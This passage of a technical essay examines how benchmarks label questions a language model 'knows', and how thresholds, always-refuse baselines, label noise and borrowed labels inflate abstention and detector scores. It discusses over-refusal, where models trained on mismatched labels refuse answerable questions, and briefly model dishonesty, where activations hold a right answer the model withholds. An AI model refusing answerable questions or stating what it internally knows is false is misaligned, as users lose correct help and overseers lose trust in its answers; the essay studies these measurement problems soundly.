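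Another solution is to give the model the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one of MASK's six categories, in which the prompt privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Because the relevant information is in the prompt, no one has to work out what the model had stored.

The hardest case is hidden knowledge, where a model's activations encode the right answer but the model doesn't give it. Suppose a model answers "Belmopan" a thousand times, while a classifier on its activations ranks the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", first. The activations contain some information about the right answer, but that alone doesn't make the thousand answers lies. To call them lies, the evaluator would also have to show that the model can use the stored answer, for instance that it gives this answer when the incentives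 change.

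## How the labelling rule changes benchmark results

In an early study of how the threshold affects results, Cheng and colleagues labelled the TriviaQA questions for Llama-2-7b-chat at each of the ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. At their default of 1.0, which requires all ten sampled answers to be correct, 54.95% of TriviaQA test questions and 75.35% of Natural Questions test questions are labelled unknown.

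They report three rates, each as a share of all test questions:

- **Correct answers**, whatever the question's label.
- **Right refusals**, meaning refusals of questions labelled unknown.
- The **truthful rate**, which is the sum of the two.

Wrong answers score zero, as do refusals to answer known questions. The table compares prompting the model to say when it doesn't know an answer with five ways of training it to do so. Cheng and colleagues don't report the last row, which is calculated from the share of questions with each label.

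| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: right refusals | TriviaQA: truthful | NQ: correct | NQ: right refusals | NQ: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% |
| Best of ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% |
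| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% |
| HIR | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 15.40% | 56.90% | 72.30% |
| Always refusing | 0% | 54.95% | 54.95% | 0% | 75.35% | 75.35% |

DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. "Best of ten" draws ten replies and returns the one a separate scoring model ranks highest, and PPO uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the scoring model gives to replies. HIR trains on the labels from all ten thresholds at once, with an instruction in each prompt that sets how readily the model should answer. A user can then change the instruction to make the model answer more or less readily, without retraining it.

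Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model separately on the labels from each threshold. As the threshold rose, correct answers fell but correct refusals rose by more, so the truthful rate went up. With DPO, it rose from 72.39% at a threshold of 0.5 to 77.89% at 1.0. They conclude that a high threshold helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

One DPO variant showed the opposite trend, falling from 74.28% at a threshold of 0.5 to 66.14% at 1.0. At 1.0, it sometimes failed to reproduce the standard refusal sentence that the grader searches for.

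### The score of a model that always refuses

A model that refuses every question has a truthful rate equal to the share of questions labelled unknown. This rate is 54.95% on TriviaQA, well below every method in the table, but 75.35% on Natural Questions, three percentage points above the best trained model.

On Natural Questions, the methods' ranking is the same as their ranking by correct refusals. On TriviaQA, where the labels are more evenly split, the two rankings differ, and best-of-ten replaces HIR in first place. The change of winner may therefore depend more on how often each model refuses than on how well it chooses which questions to refuse.

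The same problem affects comparisons between thresholds. Raising the threshold only adds unknown labels, so a refusal that counts as truthful at a low threshold still counts at a higher one, and correct answers count at every threshold. If a model's replies are fixed, its truthful rate can therefore rise with the threshold but never fall.

The invented bank of 1,000 questions from earlier sections shows the size of the effect. The last column is for a model that refuses half the questions at random, and so has no self-knowledge.

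| Rule | Always answers | Always refuses | Refuses half at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 42% | 19% | 30% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 42% | 55% | 49% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| All 10 | 42% | 91% | 66% |

Part of the increase comes from questions on which both a refusal and an answer can count as truthful. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing the all-ten rule. If it fails, a refusal counts as truthful, and so does a correct answer, which the model still gives 90% of the time when it answers.

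In Cheng and colleagues' results, a fine-tuned model correctly answered some questions labelled "unknown". The model refused 19.24% of all test questions despite their "known" label and answered the other known questions, which made up 25.81% of the test set. It answered 28.57% of the test set correctly, so at least 2.76% of the test questions were labelled unknown but answered correctly. That is almost a third of the unknown questions it answered.

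Training on a high threshold may still improve self-knowledge, but a rising truthful rate can't show that it does. Fairer tests would score the models from all ten thresholds against the same test labels, or compare how often a model refuses unknown and known questions. The fine-tuned model refused 84% of unknown questions and 43% of known ones, a gap of 41 points. A model that always refuses, or refuses at random, has a gap of zero.

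Comparisons between models of different sizes need the same care, because the truthful rate includes correct answers. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-70b-chat had a truthful rate of 80.55%, compared with 74.75% for the 7b model, and Cheng and colleagues infer that larger models are better at recognising what they know. But correct answers made up 57.78 of the 70b model's 80.55 points, and a model that answered every question correctly would score 100% without having to recognise any limit to its knowledge.

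The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids much of this, because refusing everything earns zero at every threshold and wrong answers lose points. It also requires only a grade for each answer, so the test questions don't have to be labelled as known or unknown.

Counting only wrong answers has the opposite weakness, because a system that always refuses would get a perfect score. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a system that lets Gemma-4-12B answer an Arabic question only if a separate trial answer was correct. Wrong answers fell from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%. The share of questions answered correctly is a more useful measure, and it fell from 8.5% without the check to 6.9% with it. Even that result is optimistic for a real detector, because the check uses the gold answer.

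### Detector scores without the middle questions

Detectors usually give each question a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise a detector's quality with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which earlier sections call AUC. It is the chance that a random answerable question gets a higher score than a random unanswerable one, with ties counting as half. A detector with no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

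AUROC doesn't change when one class becomes more common, as long as each class still contains the same kind of questions. A model that always refuses gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. But dropping the questions that the model answers correctly in only some samples does change the kind of questions in each class, because it leaves only those that are easiest to tell apart.

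Aijaz and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95 from a test of this sort, which compared known facts only with facts the model never answered correctly in eight samples. The signal seems real, since question length alone reached at most 0.58 and popularity alone at most 0.60. Matching the two groups for question length lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 0.89 to 0.83. But Aijaz and colleagues point out that harder comparisons, such as known facts against all others, remain untested.

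Scores are lower on test sets that keep questions the model answers correctly in only some samples. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* graded one greedy answer to each question and kept all valid attempts. The model's P(True) score had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open, while the trained selector had 0.85 and 0.79. An and colleagues divided TriviaQA questions into ten groups by their distance from a probe's boundary between known and unknown. In the group nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6.

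These studies use different models, questions and detectors, so dropping questions with intermediate success rates can't account for the whole difference. The invented question bank isolates the effect of dropping them. The "perfect" detector in the table ranks questions by their exact success rate. The "coarse" detector identifies only the easiest and hardest groups, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, and gives every question in between the same score.

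| Test labels | Perfect detector | Coarse detector |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer, all questions kept | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| At least 5 of 10, all questions kept | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| At least 8 of 10, all questions kept | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| At least 8 or at most 2 of 10, the rest dropped | 0.999 | 0.96 |

The coarse detector provides no information about 550 of the 1,000 questions, yet it still scores 0.96 when questions in the middle of the accuracy range are dropped. The gap between it and the perfect detector shrinks from about 0.1 under the majority rule to about 0.04. Dropping the middle questions therefore raises scores and makes a good detector harder to distinguish from a mediocre one.

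In the first row, even a detector given every question's success rate reaches an AUROC of only 0.86, because whether a single sampled answer is correct depends partly on chance. An AUROC of 0.85 could therefore be close to the best possible on one test set and unimpressive on another.

### AUROC when some labels are wrong

Suppose a fraction *a* of the questions labelled answerable are really unanswerable, and a fraction *b* of those labelled unanswerable are really answerable. If the mistakes are random within each true class, then

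observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Suppose we draw one question with each label. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the detector then ranks the pair in the order the labels imply with probability equal to its true AUROC. Both labels are wrong with probability ab, and that chance becomes one minus the true AUROC. Otherwise the two questions belong to the same true class, so the chance is one half. Weighting each chance by the probability of its case and adding the results gives the formula. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states an equivalent result in terms of a detector's ranking error.

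If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 will have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.86. This drop could easily exceed the difference between two published detectors.

The formula depends on the labelling mistakes being random. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) assumes, in these terms, that mislabelled questions have the same distribution as correctly labelled ones from the same true class. Sampling noise breaks this assumption because it mostly mislabels questions close to the threshold, and a good detector also gives those questions middling scores.

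If a tenth of each class is mislabelled, and all the mislabelled questions lie right at the border, a perfect detector has an observed AUROC of 0.99, while the formula predicts 0.90. An unanswerable question mislabelled as answerable lies just below the threshold, so the detector still ranks it above the correctly labelled unanswerable questions, which lie further down. The ranking disagrees with the labels only when both questions in a pair are mislabelled, which happens 1% of the time.

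The invented question bank shows the same pattern. With a threshold of eight out of ten, nearly a third of the "answerable" labels are wrong, and the formula would lower a perfect score to 0.84, but the table above gives 0.97.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study label noise that is heaviest near the boundary between two classes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best ranking for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. For an imperfect ranking, how far it falls short on the noisy labels gives only a bound on how far it falls short on the clean ones, whereas under random noise one can be converted exactly into the other. In one experiment they flipped 12% of the labels on images of handwritten digits, most often near the boundary. An ordinary linear classifier trained on these noisy labels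 still matched 98.5% of the clean test labels.

The chance that a model answers a question correctly at least eight times out of ten always rises with its success rate on that question, so ranking questions by success rate remains the best strategy, however few samples there are. Two imperfect detectors could still swap places in the benchmark results.

Grading errors can lower benchmark results more than the formula predicts. Suppose the model always answers a question with a correct name that is missing from the alias list. The labelling rule marks the question "unanswerable", but the detector correctly gives it a very high score. If such questions make up a tenth of the unanswerable group and outrank every question labelled answerable, a perfect detector scores 0.90 instead of the predicted 0.95. A discard band doesn't remove these questions, because none of their samples is graded correct.

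### Training on fewer, cleaner labels

An and colleagues test whether dropping doubtful questions helps when training a model to abstain. Their method, GeoDe, keeps the quarter of questions farthest from a probe's boundary between known and unknown. They train the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then apply it to the other 77,622 training questions and label them using its predictions instead of the model's answers.

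The results are scored by "reliability", which combines an answering score and an abstaining score. The answering score is the harmonic mean of the share of known questions answered correctly and the share of answers that are correct. The abstaining score is the harmonic mean of the share of unknown questions refused and the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions. Reliability is the harmonic mean of these two scores, multiplied by 100, so a model that always refuses or always answers scores zero.

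The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. All the models were trained on TriviaQA, so the scores on Natural Questions show how well the training carries over.

| Training questions | Labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection (R-Tuning) | One answer | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| All right or all wrong (R-Tuning-01) | Ten answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Random selection (Probe-Tuning) | Probe | 73.3 | 59.4 |
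| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | Probe | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | Probe | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | Probe | 73.2 | 58.0 |

On TriviaQA, replacing correctness-based labels with the probe's labels lowered reliability by 1.7 points when the questions were chosen at random. Selecting the farthest quarter of questions then raised it by 4.3 points, so the benefit seems to come from the choice of questions, not from better labels. The three subsets each contain a quarter of the questions, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between them.

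The mix of known and unknown questions could still affect the results, since the farthest quarter may have a different mix from the nearest. In a separate experiment with 20,000 training questions, An and colleagues found that raising the share of known questions increased both correct and wrong answers.

GeoDe's lead over the all-right-or-all-wrong rule also depends on where the probe reads the activations. The scores above come from a probe that reads them just before the answer. With a probe that reads them after the answer, GeoDe scored 75.6 on TriviaQA, below the simpler rule's 76.2, and the two tied at 60.0 on Natural Questions. GeoDe's clearer advantage may be that it requires less sampling, because it needs sampled answers only for the questions that train the probe, while the simpler rule needs ten for every question.

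Keeping too little data did more harm than keeping doubtful questions:

| Share of questions kept | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 68.1 | 52.6 |
| 12.5% | 73.4 | 57.4 |
| 25% | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| 50% | 75.6 | 59.4 |
| 75% | 75.4 | 58.9 |

Raising the share of questions used for training from 25% to 75% lowered the TriviaQA score by 2.2 points, and cutting it from 25% to 6.25%, or about 4,900 questions, lowered the score by 9.5 points. An and colleagues attribute the drop below 25% to too few training examples and the drop above 25% to noise near the boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions.

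Reliability still depends on the share of unknown questions, although a model can no longer score well by always refusing. Qwen3-8B answers only 5.6% of SimpleQA correctly. If it refused half of those questions at random and answered the rest as accurately as before, its reliability score would be about 17. R-Tuning scored 21.0 and GeoDe 21.7, so neither was far above random refusal. On TriviaQA, random refusal would score about 50.

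### Labels moved between models

Reusing one model's labels for another would avoid repeating the sampling, but the results of two studies seem to conflict on whether this works. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat had a truthful rate on TriviaQA of 74.75% when trained on its own labels, 69.0% when trained on Mistral's and 61.9% when trained on Baichuan's. In contrast, Aijaz and colleagues found that 76% to 99% of the facts labelled unknown for one model were also unknown to a model from another family.

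Base rates explain much of the difference. In Aijaz and colleagues' bank, 67% to 93% of the facts are unknown, depending on the model, so most facts picked at random would be correctly labelled unknown. They report that borrowed labels beat this baseline by 4 to 22 percentage points. On TriviaQA, 55% of the questions are unknown to Llama-2-7b-chat, so the baseline there is lower.

Even labels with high precision can wrongly mark a large share of the facts a model can answer as unknown. Suppose 850 of 1,000 facts are unknown to a model, and another model's labels mark 850 facts as unknown with 93% precision. About 60 of those labels are wrong, which is only 7% of the marked facts but 40% of the 150 facts that the first model can answer at least some of the time. Training the first model on these labels would teach it to refuse questions about those 60 facts.

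Cheng and colleagues measured the harm from training a model on labels made for another model, and found that most of it came from the model refusing questions it could answer. Those label sets also marked more questions as unknown, so matching the share of unknown labels before training would show how much of the harm comes from putting questions in the wrong group.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict which questions a model would get right, using either its own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. For most models, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models across five families had no consistent advantage in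 predicting their own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models hides the difference. On factual questions, pairs of models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detects general difficulty will do well for either model. They tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions for all three factual datasets, but not for mathematics.

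The advantage was small. On TriviaQA, the reported figures imply that probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC of about 0.75 over all questions, averaged over layers. On the questions where the models differed, the probes' AUROC was only between 0.5 and 0.6. Those questions may be harder to predict partly because the model is less certain about them.

Labels borrowed from another model mostly reflect which questions are hard for models in general. They are good enough for a first pass over obscure facts, where most models fail. They are much less useful for questions that one model can answer and another can't, which is where model-specific labels matter.

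### What a benchmark should report

Two benchmarks that use the same questions and the label "unknown" may still not be comparable, because their labelling rules can differ. Benchmark developers should therefore publish the full rule, including how to label a question that falls exactly on a threshold and whether refusals count as wrong answers. The unclear GSM8K thresholds in GRADE show that these details matter in practice.

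It should also publish the number of questions with each possible number of correct answers. For the invented bank with ten samples, this takes one line:

| Correct answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 186 | 121 | 78 | 81 | 87 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 55 | 67 | 94 |

For any threshold, a reader can use this to work out the label shares, the discarded share and the score for always refusing. Releasing the count for each question would also let researchers relabel the data and rescore their detectors.

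If the rule drops questions, benchmark results should include the share dropped for every model and dataset. Such a rule drops different questions for different models, so their detectors are tested on different sets. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC for GRADE on filtered questions. Scoring GRADE again with the dropped questions restored and labelled by a single threshold would show how much the filter contributes to those scores.

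The number of questions in each class also matters. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares four detectors on 200 TriviaQA questions, of which Llama-3.2-3B answered 12 correctly and Qwen2.5-3B answered 5. A simple word-overlap baseline ranked first for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.836, but third for Qwen. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers spread, ranked first for Qwen with 0.892. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, so neither lead was statistically reliable. Both models' accuracies are also low for TriviaQA, where An and colleagues' 8B models scored 55% and 66%. A strict grader may partly explain this.

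A retest on fresh samples shows how many labels would change by chance. The share that change should be reported separately for each label, because a large, stable "unknown" group can make the overall share look small even when labels are unstable for questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. A small sample of the grader's decisions should also be checked by hand, because a retest repeats the same grading mistakes.

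Every results table should include trivial baselines. For models that can abstain, the baselines are always refusing, always answering, and refusing at random as often as the trained model does. For detectors, they include question length, the popularity of the question's subject, and a probe trained on another model's activations.

*PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to any AUROC above 0.85. It resamples the test questions and requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 0.80. It shuffles the labels and checks that the AUROC falls to about 0.5. It also flags any detector that scores within 0.05 of a text-only baseline.

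Results at several thresholds show whether a ranking depends on the threshold chosen. On NQ-Open, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that at a threshold of 0.65, its trained selector has an average score per question of −0.016, compared with −0.060 for the P(True) filter. At 0.85, the filter scores higher, at −0.002 compared with −0.008, because it withheld its answers to all but one of 500 questions and lost points only for that one, which it got wrong.
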